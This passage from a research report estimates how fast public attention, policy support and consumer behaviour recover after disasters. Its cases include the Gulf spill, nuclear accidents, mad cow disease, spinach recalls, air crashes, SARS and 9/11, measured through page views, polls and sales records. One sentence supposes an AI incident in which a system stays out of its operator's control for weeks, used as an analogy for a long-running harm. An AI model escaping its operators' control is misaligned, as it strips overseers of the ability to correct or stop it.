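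The most obvious explanation for the story's long run is that the harm was still going on. The leak kept producing news, including attempts to cap the well, oil reaching new beaches, and documents about BP's decisions before the explosion. Official estimates of the flow rose from 1,000 barrels a day to as many as 60,000. Events in the Gulf made up 47% of the coverage, and Pew's researchers credit this steady news from the scene with keeping the story from turning into political commentary, which is what usually happens with major events.

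Coverage of the BP spill fell from 44% to 15% of the newshole while oil was still pouring out. The peak week had unusual political events, including a presidential address from the Oval Office, a $20 billion compensation fund and the appearance of BP's chief executive before Congress. The continuing spill therefore seems to have kept coverage at 12% to 20%, while events in Washington pushed it higher. Even a continuing harm may not stay in the news for long if it is far from the audience. The Haitian earthquake killed about a quarter of a million people, and American outlets moved on when the country had barely begun to recover.

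Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017, resembles the spill. Arnold and colleagues found that its hashtag had the lowest peak of the eight most damaging storms, yet took 175 days to reach 90% of its total attention. They attribute this to the long crisis that followed, in which more than 3,000 people died. A story can also last because nobody knows what happened. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. In *The Dynamics of Public Attention to Online Disaster Information*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found 505 different videos about it on one Chinese news site in the following two months. The average video appeared 11 or 12 days after the first. They stopped counting after two months, so the study doesn't show when interest ended.

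An AI incident that ended within a day would probably follow the pattern of the crashes, while one in which a system stayed out of its operator's control for weeks would be closer to the spill.

### When the news continues and the audience leaves

Public interest can fall while news coverage continues. *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that Reddit comments and Wikipedia views fell sharply after their peak in the countries it examined, although the pandemic and the news coverage continued. *Information Seeking Responses to News of Local COVID-19 Cases* (2020) found that searches for terms such as "coronavirus" and "hand sanitizer" jumped immediately after American states announced their first cases but stayed high only briefly, even as governments took stronger measures.

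For the spill, by contrast, Pew concluded that the public became interested earlier than the media and stayed interested longer. Between 28 June and 25 July, the spill made up 12% to 20% of news coverage, well below its peak, while 43% to 59% of Americans told Pew they were following it "very closely".

The two results may differ because attention was measured differently. Someone who has already looked up a disease's symptoms has no reason to search for them again, but may still follow the news every evening and say so in a survey. Searches would then fall while the survey showed continued interest. The surveys on the spill did not all agree either. The Monkey Cage (2010), a blog by political scientists, reported that the share of Americans who named disaster response as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll fell by 11 points between June and July. People could apparently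 keep following a story after they stopped considering it the most important problem.

It is also unclear whether news outlets lead public attention or follow it. The COVID-19 study found that people responded more to the news than to the number of cases. But Zhu and colleagues found that rises in public attention to Flight 370 came before rises in the number of videos. Both patterns are plausible, since outlets can also see which stories people open and supply more of them.

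### Data breaches

Evidence on breaches is thinner and suggests that attention is brief and limited to few people. A 2012 post on the security blog rud.is reported a burst of Google searches after thieves stole passwords from LinkedIn, which lasted about a week at most. Bhagavatula et al. (2021) checked the browsing records of 303 people and found that only 16% had visited a page about any of six major security incidents between 2014 and 2017. Even among 59 people who probably had a credit report with Equifax, a credit agency that lost the data of millions of customers in 2017, only 15 had read about the breach online. The records do not cover everything people read on their phones, but Bhagavatula et al. report that the numbers remain low after allowing for this.

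Awareness of the same breach was much more common and lasted longer. The loan-comparison company LendEDU surveyed 1,000 American adults, and TDWI (2018), a research and training organisation for data professionals, reported the results. Immediately after the breach became public, 84.2% knew of it, and a year later 72.9% did. At that rate of decline, awareness would take nearly five years to halve, although two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast. Most people who knew about the breach must have heard of it from sources other than web pages about it, such as television or friends. Page views therefore miss a large share of the people an incident reaches, and they are a poor guide to what people still remember.

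### What the counts leave out

Wikipedia views and Google searches tend to rise and fall together, so agreement between them adds little confirmation. Both measure how often people look something up, not whether they want stricter rules or none. For example, a frightened passenger, a student and an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated each add one view to a crash article.

Attention also varies by region. García-Gavilanes and colleagues estimated that a crash by a North American airline draws about 47 times as many views on English Wikipedia as one by an African airline with the same number of deaths. On Spanish Wikipedia, Latin American airlines had a similar advantage over African ones. Arnold and colleagues cite a study that found a similar bias in American television, where a disaster in Africa would need 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.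 Region may affect the speed of decline less than the amount of attention, since the first phase was about as long on the English and Spanish Wikipedias.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a paper that uses page views to rank events by attention, lists two further problems. An event that is enormous in one country can look minor in English-language page views, and readers can split between several articles, such as one on a killing and another on the protests that followed. Splitting can also distort measurements of how attention fades. If readers move from the article on an accident to a newer one on the official inquiry, views of the first article will fall even though interest has not.

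A link between attention and votes is even harder to establish. Igarashi and colleagues cite research that found a relationship between Wikipedia views and election turnout, but interest in an election differs from interest in an accident, and turnout doesn't show which issue brought people to the polls. Wikipedia's totals also count views instead of people. Fifty campaigners who each read an article twenty times in a month produce as many views as a thousand people who each read it once, but the campaigners are more likely to write to a legislator.

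## What repeated opinion surveys show

Unlike page views, which show only that somebody looked up an accident, surveys show what people wanted done about it. American pollsters have asked the same questions about nuclear power and offshore oil drilling for decades, so researchers can follow opinion through several accidents and for years afterwards. Pollsters measure importance by asking people to name the country's most important problem, perceived risk by asking how safe a technology is, and policy support by asking whether people favour, for example, more reactors. These answers can change separately, so somebody may stop naming an oil spill as the top problem and still oppose new drilling.

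### The Gulf oil spill

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill is a good test of whether perceived importance fades fastest, because pollsters measured both importance and policy support several times within a year. In early May, about two weeks after the explosion, 1% of Americans named disaster response as the country's most important problem. By mid-June 18% did, according to Gallup's *In U.S., Economy, Oil Spill Rank as Most Important Problems* (2010). Since Gallup began asking the question monthly in 2001, only terrorism had risen more in one month, by 46 points after the attacks of September 2001. Hurricane Katrina raised mentions of natural disasters by 13 points.

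The share fell to 7% in July and, according to Gallup (2010), to 3% in August. Measured from a 1% baseline, the response shrank from 17 points to 2 in about two months, a half-life of just under three weeks. July's figure fits the same rate of decline.

Support for drilling recovered much more slowly. Pew Research Center's *News Interest Index March 17-20, 2011 Omnibus Final Topline* (2011) lists the share of Americans who favoured more drilling in US waters: 63% in February 2010, 54% in May, 44% in June, 51% in October and 57% in March 2011. Support was 19 points below its February level in June and 6 points below it nine months later, which implies that the drop had a half-life of between five and six months. YouGov (2011) reported almost the same result from the Economist/YouGov poll, with 62% in favour before the spill, 44% in June 2010 and 57% the following April.

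| What people told pollsters | Before | At the height of the spill | Later | Rough half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster response is the top problem | 1% (early May 2010) | 18% (June 2010) | 3% (August 2010) | 3 weeks |
| More offshore drilling is a good idea | 63% (February 2010) | 44% (June 2010) | 57% (March 2011) | 5 to 6 months |
| Energy should come before the environment | 50% (March 2010) | 39% (May 2010) | 50% (March 2011) | Too few readings |

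The figures in the bottom row come from Mother Jones' *Environment Making Comeback Except Among Republicans* (2010) and Gallup's *In U.S., Expanding Energy Output Still Trumps Green Concerns* (2011).

The half-life of the drop in support for drilling depends on the baseline. Support was 68% in April 2009 and was already slipping before the explosion. If 68% is the right baseline, the half-life is about eight months. With either baseline, the share of people who called the spill the top problem fell back roughly ten times as fast as support for drilling recovered. In October 2010, hardly any voters called the spill the top problem, but support for drilling was still 12 points below its February level.

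A problem's perceived importance may fade fastest partly because of how pollsters measure it. People name whatever problem comes to mind first, so one problem's share of answers can fall because another's has grown. In July 2010, the month BP capped its leaking Gulf of Mexico well, 64% of Americans named some aspect of the economy, according to Gallup's *Economy Dominates as Nation's Most Important Problem* (2010). Answers also seem to follow the news closely. Poll mentions of the disaster and the spill's share of news coverage both peaked in mid-June and had fallen to 3% by mid-August.

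Pew Research Center's *Post Spill, Still Drill?* (2010) found that in May 2010, 55% of Americans called the spill a major environmental disaster, yet 54% still favoured more offshore drilling. Support had fallen by 13 points among both Democrats and independents, but not among Republicans. Republican support must have fallen in the next few weeks, because it then rose by nearly 20 points between June and the following March.

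*Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion* used a 12-wave panel survey between 2008 and 2010 to compare views on drilling before and after the spill. According to a summary in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017), places whose economies depended on the oil industry became more favourable to drilling than other places did.

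Support for drilling reached 65% in March 2012, slightly above its level before the spill. Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Oil and Gas Production Grows* (2012) linked the rise to the price of petrol, which had risen 17% since the start of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll* (2012). The recovery therefore reflects both fading concern about spills and growing concern about fuel costs, so the half-life of concern about spills alone may be longer than five or six months.

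### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Repeated surveys on nuclear power go back to the 1970s. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the polling firm Harris found that supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that this lead fell to 1 point shortly after the accident and recovered to 19 by August. These figures imply that the drop had a half-life of about two and a half months.

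The presidential commission that investigated the accident published its report in late October 1979, and opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters led by only 12 points, although the trend through August had pointed to an almost complete recovery by then. A reminder brought part of the response back, as happens with page views after a new plane crash.

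The accident probably did not cause all of the 14-point shortfall that remained in January, because opposition had been growing for months beforehand and the lead would probably have been smaller than 26 points by 1980 without it. In October 1978, Harris had found 56% of people against a plant in their own community and 35% in favour. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no change.

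Gallup asked a question closer to a demand for regulation: whether the country should cut back nuclear operations until it had stricter rules. According to a Gallup review of old polls, 40% said yes in 1976, 66% just after Three Mile Island, 55% in 1980 and 66% again in 1986, after the Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine. In 1980, support was still 15 points above its 1976 level, down from 26 points above it just after Three Mile Island. This suggests that demand for stricter rules takes a year or more to halve, although the baseline is old, from three years before the accident.

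American support for new reactors fell most during a period without a new accident. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) includes a series in which the share favouring more plants fell from 61% in 1976, when the series begins, to 47% in November 1980 and 27% in April 1983. Part of the drop may reflect a change of pollster, since Harris took part in the earlier surveys.

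Researchers have disagreed about whether Three Mile Island or Chernobyl mattered more. Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* that much of the shift in the early 1980s coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. According to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent and Chernobyl turned that ambivalence into lasting opposition.

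The timing in the ABC series supports the first account. Support was already down to 26% in January 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl. It fell from 28% to 19% in the three weeks after news of the explosion, and was 22% in 1990. In March 1999 a national poll found 26% in favour and 60% opposed, so support had returned to its low pre-Chernobyl level. Chernobyl may still have helped keep it there, but surveys cannot show what would have happened without the accident.

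### Fukushima

After a tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, American pollsters reported changes in support for nuclear power ranging from no decline to a 14-point drop. Their results differed largely because they compared different dates.

| Pollster's question | Last reading before | Reading after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote more use of nuclear power? (Pew) | 45% (October 2010) | 39% (March 2011) | −6 |
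| Build more plants? (ABC/Washington Post) | 44% (July 2008) | 33% (April 2011) | −11 |
| Build more plants? (CBS) | 57% (2008) | 43% (March 2011) | −14 |
| Use nuclear power for electricity? (Gallup) | 57% (early March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) | 0 |

The CBS figures come from Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues. Both large falls are measured from baselines almost three years old. Pew's support figure had already dropped from 52% in February 2010 to 45% in May 2010, during the Gulf spill and ten months before Fukushima, so some of the decline measured from the older baselines probably predates Fukushima. Pew's 39% was also no lower than its figure in September 2005, when there had been no recent accident.

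Pew's figure was back to 44% a year later. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) found that 57% favoured nuclear power, the same share as in a poll from a few days before the accident. Gallup's annual survey would therefore show no response, although the other pollsters found one in the weeks after the accident. In earthquake-prone California, the effect lasted at least four months. PPIC's *Support Drops for More Nuclear Plants, Rises for Offshore Drilling* (2011) found that 30% favoured new plants in July 2011, down from 44% a year earlier.

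The change in opinion varied widely between countries. Latré, Perko and Thijssen analysed answers that pollsters collected from 23,331 people in 41 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. They left out Japan because it was the only country that experienced the Fukushima accident directly. Overall support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. It stayed level in Spain and fell by 1 percentage point in Colombia, 12 in South Korea, 14 in China and 19 in Iraq.

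Countries nearer to Japan had larger falls in support for nuclear power, but this pattern disappeared without China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam in the sample. Countries that were building reactors also had larger falls, but only if the sample included China and Russia. Press freedom and the share of electricity from nuclear power made no clear difference. An earlier analysis of the same survey by Kim and colleagues had found that support fell more in countries further from Japan.

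*The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* repeated an earlier analysis with opinion data from 1996 to 2016 and found that national conditions explained little, apart from dependence on nuclear power. The studies disagree even about dependence, so a country's basic characteristics are weak predictors of how strongly its public will react.

The survey also has a weak baseline. It asked people for their present view, then whether they knew about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then for the view they had held before the earthquake. People therefore had the accident in mind when they recalled their earlier view, and Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the fall. Because the survey asked each person only once, a few weeks after the accident, it also cannot show how long the change lasted.

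*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (2013) has a better baseline, because it used separate surveys from 2005 to 2011. Support for and trust in nuclear power collapsed in Japan after the accident, while British attitudes hardly changed. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time*, which uses repeated surveys in Japan, notes that few studies compare attitudes before and after a disaster.

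### Support for nuclear power since 2011

In the United States, support for using nuclear power reached its lowest point in Gallup's series five years after Fukushima. It was 62% in 2010, 57% in 2012 and 51% in 2015, then fell to 44% in March 2016, when a majority was opposed for the first time. Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, noted that no major nuclear accident had happened in those five years and attributed the fall to cheap fuel, which made nuclear power seem less necessary.

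Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support for nuclear power had recovered to 61% by March 2025. Gallup suggested that inflation since 2021 had contributed to the recovery. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm with ties to the nuclear industry, likewise found that people who considered energy a more serious problem were more favourable to nuclear power.

Energy prices cannot fully explain the rise in support for nuclear power. Support rose by 10 points between 2022 and 2025, while the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% to 35%. Over the same period, leaders of both parties had come to favour more reactors, and technology companies had begun to want the electricity for data centres.

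Surveys from 2026 show support still high or rising:

- In March, 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021 and 32% in 2019, according to Gallup (2026). The same poll found 45% in favour of a plant in their area and 53% against, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001.
- In the same month, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) notes that interviews took place during a military conflict with Iran that had raised petrol prices.
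- Worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, according to ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026).

Some people still oppose nuclear power because they fear accidents. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 44% of opponents of new plants gave safety as their main reason. But people also gave safety as a reason before Fukushima, so this is not evidence of a lasting effect from any one accident.

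### Why judgements of safety hardly moved

Three Mile Island barely changed how dangerous people thought nuclear power was, although the availability heuristic predicts that a vivid accident will make a technology seem more dangerous. Between Harris polls taken in October 1978 and the week after the accident, the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points. After Fukushima, a majority of Americans still thought nuclear plants safe, even though they did not dismiss the accident as a foreign problem. Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* (2011) found that only 24% thought American plants were safer by design than Japanese ones.

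Gallup (2019) reported that the share of people who thought nuclear plants were safe later fell to 47%, during years without a major accident. People who see less need for nuclear power may also judge it less safe.

Support for nuclear power can fall while the total share of people who call plants safe stays the same, if people move from "very safe" to "somewhat safe". In the ABC News/Washington Post poll of April 2011, 84% of the "very safe" group favoured new plants, compared with 33% of the "somewhat safe" group. After Three Mile Island, the "very safe" group shrank by 5 points and the "somewhat safe" group grew by 8. Nuclear power could lose many supporters through a shift of that kind, although some people may have lowered their safety rating because they already opposed it.

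On this evidence, the importance people give an issue fades much faster than their support for policies to address it. Perceived risk rose too little for its decline to be measured, so it cannot be compared with the other two.

### What surveys cannot settle

Small changes in the wording of a question can shift poll results more than a major accident does. In polls after Three Mile Island, 67% to 75% of people approved of a temporary halt to new nuclear plants until the government had answered the safety questions, but only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Resources for the Future calculated that opposition could shift by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance about safety the question contained.

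The same problem affects comparisons between surveys in the same year. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) reported that 45% of Americans supported the use of nuclear power, while only 26% in the poll mentioned earlier wanted more plants. In 2026, ecoAmerica found that 81% thought it important to use nuclear power "together with wind and solar" for affordable electricity, while 46% told Gallup they wanted more emphasis on nuclear power. A half-life calculated from two differently worded questions may therefore reflect only the difference in wording.

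Public opinion can recover without a matching change in what governments and companies do. By January 1980, less than a year after the Three Mile Island accident, supporters of new reactors again outnumbered opponents. Yet Gallup wrote in 2019 that the accident had effectively stopped the expansion of American nuclear power, with no new plants for 30 years. Pew also cites high construction costs and the problem of storing waste, so public fear was not the only reason.

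Survey answers also don't always match what people do, since answering a question doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. In one poll after Three Mile Island, only 25% of people chose nuclear power over "cutting back" on their own energy use. Researchers would need the others' electricity bills to tell whether they actually used less.

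## What purchase and travel records show

Shop and airline records show what people did after an incident, regardless of what they told pollsters. Most are daily, weekly or monthly, so they can show a response that fades within a season. However, they don't include people's reasons. Economists who studied the same incident have also reported very different recovery times.

### Mad cow disease in the United States

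On 23 December 2003 the US government announced the country's first case of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in a cow in Washington State. Infected beef can give people variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which has no treatment and is always fatal. Three pairs of economists measured how American shoppers responded, and their estimates of how long the response lasted range from two weeks to more than eight months.

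Kuchler and Tegene (2007), in *U.S. Consumers Had Short-Term Response to First BSE Announcements*, used a national panel of 7,000 to 9,000 households that scan their groceries at home. Using records going back to 1998, they adjusted for a long decline in fresh beef purchases, about 5.2% a year, and for the dip before every Christmas. After these adjustments, fresh beef purchases were unusually low for two weeks after the announcement, and frozen beef purchases were unusually low for one week. Frankfurter purchases fell in the second week, but so did purchases of frankfurters that contain no beef, so Kuchler and Tegene thought the drop probably had another cause.

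The response lasted longer in the records of a large supermarket chain. Schlenker and Villas-Boas (2006), in *Consumer and Market Responses to Mad-Cow Disease*, obtained daily sales from 298 of its stores in Washington State, Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia. They compared sales of each product in each store with the seasonal pattern of three other winters. Spending on beef fell by about 22% in Washington State and 26% in the eastern stores. (They report 25% and 30%, but these are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls.) Spending then returned to the seasonal pattern over about three months. In the first month, meat with "bone" in its description lost more sales than other beef, which suggests that some shoppers knew which cuts were riskier.

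Crowley and Shimazaki (2005), in *Measuring the Impact of a BSE Announcement on U.S. Retail Beef Sales*, found no lasting recovery in beef sales by August 2004, when their data ended. Their monthly sales index covered supermarkets that account for about 20% of American supermarket sales. The index was 43% lower in December 2003 than a year before, and still 19% lower in August 2004 than in August 2003. They concluded that the announcement had moved sales to a lower level, and estimated the lost revenue at about $11.1 billion.

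### How data and baseline change the answer

Crowley and Shimazaki found no statistically significant trend in revenue over the 35 months before the announcement, so they used the average of those months as their baseline. But sales in the first eleven months of 2003 were already 11% below those of 2002, and Kuchler and Tegene's longer records show a steady decline. If sales would have fallen another 5.2% over the following year anyway, the gap in August 2004 was about 15% instead of 19%, and if they would have fallen another 11%, it was 9%.

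Some of the drop also came too early or was too erratic for fear of BSE to explain it. The announcement could affect only the last nine days of December. Even if Americans had bought no beef on those days, sales for the month would have fallen by only about 29%, assuming they buy similar amounts each day. Compared with a year earlier, sales were 9% lower in February, 40% lower in March, 4% higher in May and 35% lower in June.

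Prices and promotions could produce swings like these. After inflation, the retail value of a pound of beef rose by about a third between October 2002 and November 2003. The share of beef that shops sold on special offer fell from 41.1% before the announcement to 34.9% after it. Beef advertising also fell in other countries after BSE outbreaks, according to Crowley and Shimazaki, so American shops may have cut their offers because of the announcement. In that case, part of the fall in beef purchases was a response to BSE by shops rather than by frightened customers.

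The difference between two weeks and three months probably comes mostly from the amount of data. The supermarket chain recorded more than 80,000 purchases of beef products a week. Schlenker and Villas-Boas found no fall in beef spending when they repeated their analysis with the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which follows about 200 households a week. Kuchler and Tegene had about forty times as many households but still could not reliably estimate how many fewer pounds of beef people bought. A panel of that size might detect a fall of 25% and miss one of 10%, so purchases may still have been below normal in the third week, when the panel showed no effect. But the panel covered the whole country, and the chain's customers may have reacted more strongly than most.

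Schlenker and Villas-Boas also looked at cattle futures, contracts to buy cattle at a fixed price on a later date. Prices fell by almost 20% for contracts due in two months and by less for those due in four or six, so traders apparently expected demand to recover. These prices are weaker evidence about American shoppers than they look, because they also depend on exports, which Crowley and Shimazaki thought the news had probably hurt.

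Cattle futures had also dropped in April 1996, after the television presenter Oprah Winfrey told her audience that mad cow disease had put her off burgers. There had been no American case then. The drop was more than half as large as the one in 2003, and prices recovered sooner.

The store records give the most credible estimate, a fall of about a quarter that had mostly disappeared after three months. If the gap shrank from 25% to under 3% in 13 weeks, it halved about every four weeks.

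In surveys by the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, an industry group, the share of people who had heard about mad cow disease in the past month rose from 61% in the quarter before the December announcement to 96% in the quarter after it. The share who were confident that American beef was safe from the disease also rose. Kuchler and Tegene infer that people learned about the disease and the low risk of catching it at the same time, since several federal agencies were repeating that the risk was very low.

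Shoppers in other countries reacted more strongly. Crowley and Shimazaki report that French households bought 40% less beef in November 2000, after a BSE crisis began there. Germany announced its first case that month, and at the height of the crisis its purchases were 67% lower than a year earlier. Research on Britain and Japan that Kuchler and Tegene cite found a large temporary drop and a smaller reduction that persisted.

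### Spinach in 2006

On 14 September 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told people not to eat bagged spinach, and a day later it extended the warning to all fresh spinach. Some bags contained a strain of E. coli that made 204 people ill and killed three. Shops had no American-grown fresh spinach to sell for five days. On 29 September the FDA announced that the spinach on the shelves was as safe as it had been before the outbreak.

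Arnade, Calvin and Kuchler (2010), in *Consumers' Response to the 2006 Foodborne Illness Outbreak Linked to Spinach*, used weekly sales from 2004 to 2007 to estimate how the warning about spinach changed spending on six kinds of leafy greens. They simulated spending with and without the warning, allowing for prices, seasons and long-term trends. Spending on bagged spinach was 63% lower with the warning in the third week and 17% lower in week 26.

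Those two figures imply a half-life of about 12 weeks. At that rate, the gap would have been under 2% by week 68, more than fifteen months after the warning, but the model's estimate is 10%. *Market Response to a Food Safety Shock* (Arnade, Calvin and Kuchler, 2008), an earlier version, also gives 10% for the last four weeks of the data.

A tail like this could come from the curve shape the modeller chose. In the 2008 version, Arnade and co-authors built the response from a few fixed patterns, including a permanent drop. *Food Safety and Spinach Demand* (Arnade, Kuchler and Calvin, 2011) removed most of that restriction by estimating a separate effect for each of the first 20 weeks and for short blocks of weeks after that. The table shows how much the warning reduced bagged spinach's share of spending on leafy greens.

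| Weeks since the warning | Loss of share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 3.4 |
| 36–40 | 2.3 |
| 51–55 | 2.3 |
| 61–68 | 2.8 |

The loss halved in four weeks and halved again by about week 17. From week 36 onwards it stayed between 2.3 and 2.8 points, or 16% to 20% of its peak. A forecast based on the first six months would have missed this remaining loss.

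Fear of spinach may not account for all of the lasting loss in sales. Sales of bagged spinach had grown by 7% in 2005 and by 11% in the first eight months of 2006 compared with the same months a year earlier. The baseline assumes that the upward trend would have continued, so if growth would have slowed anyway, the baseline is too high and the estimate of the lasting loss is too large.

Supply changed as well. Arnade and colleagues report that many growers ploughed up their spinach and planted romaine and other lettuces instead. Packers took spinach out of their mixed salads, some permanently. Sales figures do not show whether a customer is avoiding spinach or her shop no longer stocks the salad she used to buy.

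Shoppers could easily buy other vegetables instead. In the first week, spending on iceberg lettuce was 13% above its baseline, and spending on other loose lettuce was 20% above. By week 16 total spending on leafy greens was back to normal, although the mix had changed. Spending on loose spinach, which the FDA's warning also covered, was only 2% below its baseline by week 26 and 15% above it by week 68. Arnade and colleagues suggest that people became wary of bags in particular, because the contaminated spinach had come in bags and the news media widely quoted scientists who called the bagging process risky.

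### Crashes and airline bookings

Two crashes of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner allowed researchers to measure whether passengers avoid an aircraft that has been in the news. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used travel agents' reservations in five American states after a crash in Iowa in July 1989. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, bookings were within 10% of the expected level, so the drop in bookings had a half-life of about five weeks at most.

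*After the Crash*, a study of airlines' market shares, found no detectable resistance to the DC-10 less than a year after one crashed at Chicago in 1979. After the later crash at Sioux City, passengers avoided the DC-10 for weeks, whereas most readers of crash articles lose interest within days.

Ordinary crashes barely change total air traffic. Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, analysed monthly US domestic traffic from 1986 to 2003. Excluding the September 11 attacks, US scheduled airlines had thirty fatal accidents in that period, and the number of deaths had almost no effect on traffic. Ito and Lee suspect that passengers switch temporarily from the airline that crashed to its competitors. If so, a study of the whole industry would find no response even when a study of one airline or aircraft would find a large one.

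The effect of a crash can depend on where it happens. In May 2002 an airliner on its way to Hong Kong broke up near Penghu, a group of Taiwanese islands that depends on tourism, and all 225 people on board died. Lirn and Sheu (2009), in *The impacts of an air-crash on students' transportation choice behaviour*, report that tourist numbers in Penghu from June to December were more than 17.5% lower than in the same months of 2001. Some tourists worried about flying, while others avoided the sea, where some of the victims' bodies still lay, or feared that a visit would offend the spirits of the dead. The fall therefore reflects reluctance to visit Penghu as well as reluctance to fly.

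Airlines offered discounts of 10% to 15% for six months after the Penghu crash. Lirn and Sheu surveyed students who travelled regularly between the islands and the mainland, and found that their choice between plane and ferry changed significantly after the crash. Convincing the students that flying was safe would have attracted them more than the lower fares did.

People may also react more strongly when the same airline has a second crash. Li, Phun and colleagues (2015) were surveying people in Taiwan about a July 2014 TransAsia Airways crash when another of the airline's planes crashed (*The Effects of Aviation Accidents on Public Perception toward an Airline*). People who answered after the second crash differed significantly from earlier respondents in their trust in the airline and their willingness to use it. The survey recorded stated intentions, not ticket sales.

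### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an infectious disease that appeared in November 2002, reduced air travel more than any of these crashes. The outbreak lasted about nine months and killed nearly 800 people, mostly in Asia. According to the National Academies' *Incorporating Shock Events into Aviation Demand Forecasting and Airport Planning* (2024), monthly traffic fell by as much as 40% to 80% at the main airports of Beijing, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. International traffic worldwide took nine months to return to its earlier level.

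Travel fell most from the areas hit hardest by the disease. International traffic to the United States fell by only 4% between March and July 2003, but traffic from the worst-affected parts of Asia to Los Angeles and San Francisco fell by almost half.

Governments and the World Health Organization issued travel warnings, and some passengers faced health checks or quarantine, so fear was not the only reason for the fall in travel. The recovery also came as the outbreak ended, so it does not show how long people would have avoided a danger that was still present or whose end they could not observe.

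The nine months measure a return to the old level of traffic, not to the baseline, which was probably higher.

### September 11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate, unlike the other events described here, and they changed aviation for far longer. US air traffic in September 2001 was a third lower than a year earlier, partly because the government grounded civilian flights for several days.

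Ito and Lee separated the effects of the attacks from those of unemployment, growth in the labour force, seasons and competition from low-cost airlines. They then divided the remaining fall into a lasting part and a temporary part:

Effect in month T = lasting shift + temporary shock / T²

Here T is 1 in September 2001, 2 in October and so on. The temporary shock was about 31% in September, and under this formula it falls to about 8% in October, 3.5% in November and less than 1% by February 2002. The lasting shift was 7.4%, and it showed no sign of shrinking by November 2003, more than two years after the attacks. Ito and Lee chose the squared term because it fitted the data better than a slower decline. They also estimated the monthly gaps without assuming any shape, and found that traffic recovered until about mid-2002 and then stayed below the baseline.

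IATA's *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing from the airlines' trade association, cites another study that puts the lasting loss in US domestic travel at 12.8% to 16%. By contrast, *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events*, which covers 443 airlines around the world, found only a small effect on the industry as a whole, which it attributes to large differences in demand between airlines. The attacks may therefore have greatly reduced American travel while having little effect on travel worldwide.

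Security checks caused part of the lasting loss of air passengers in the United States. The government introduced baggage screening at different airports at different times, so researchers could compare airports with and without it. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, found that screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys at an airport by about 6%, and by about 9% at the fifty busiest airports. The number of passengers changing planes at the same airports, who did not have to go through screening, did not fall. If fear had caused the decline, it should have affected both groups.

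Baggage screening cannot explain all of the lasting loss, because many airports did not start it until the end of 2002 and the loss was already visible in the middle of that year. Fear and earlier inconveniences, such as arriving two hours before a domestic flight, may each account for some of the rest. Fear may also have faded during 2002 as screening spread, so that screening replaced fear as a cause and the total loss stayed level.

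After the September 11 attacks, some people drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, found that traffic on interstate highways increased for a year. Lirn and Sheu cite his earlier figures, which show that air travel in October, November and December 2001 was 20%, 17% and 12% below its level a year before, while highway mileage averaged 2.9% above it. Before September, mileage had been growing by 0.9%. The percentage increase in driving was small, but people drive far more miles than they fly, and driving is more dangerous per mile.

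Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and found a weaker effect later. The Max Planck Society's *More traffic deaths in wake of 9/11* gives an estimate of 1,600 extra deaths over twelve months.

Researchers have disputed whether driving increased at all after 9/11. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, responded by comparing October to December 2001 with the same months of the five previous years, state by state. The rise in road deaths varied widely between regions, and differences in how much driving increased best explained this variation. Regional evidence is more convincing than a national total, which could reflect weather, the economy or an unrelated change in road safety.

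### Costly alternatives and fading fear

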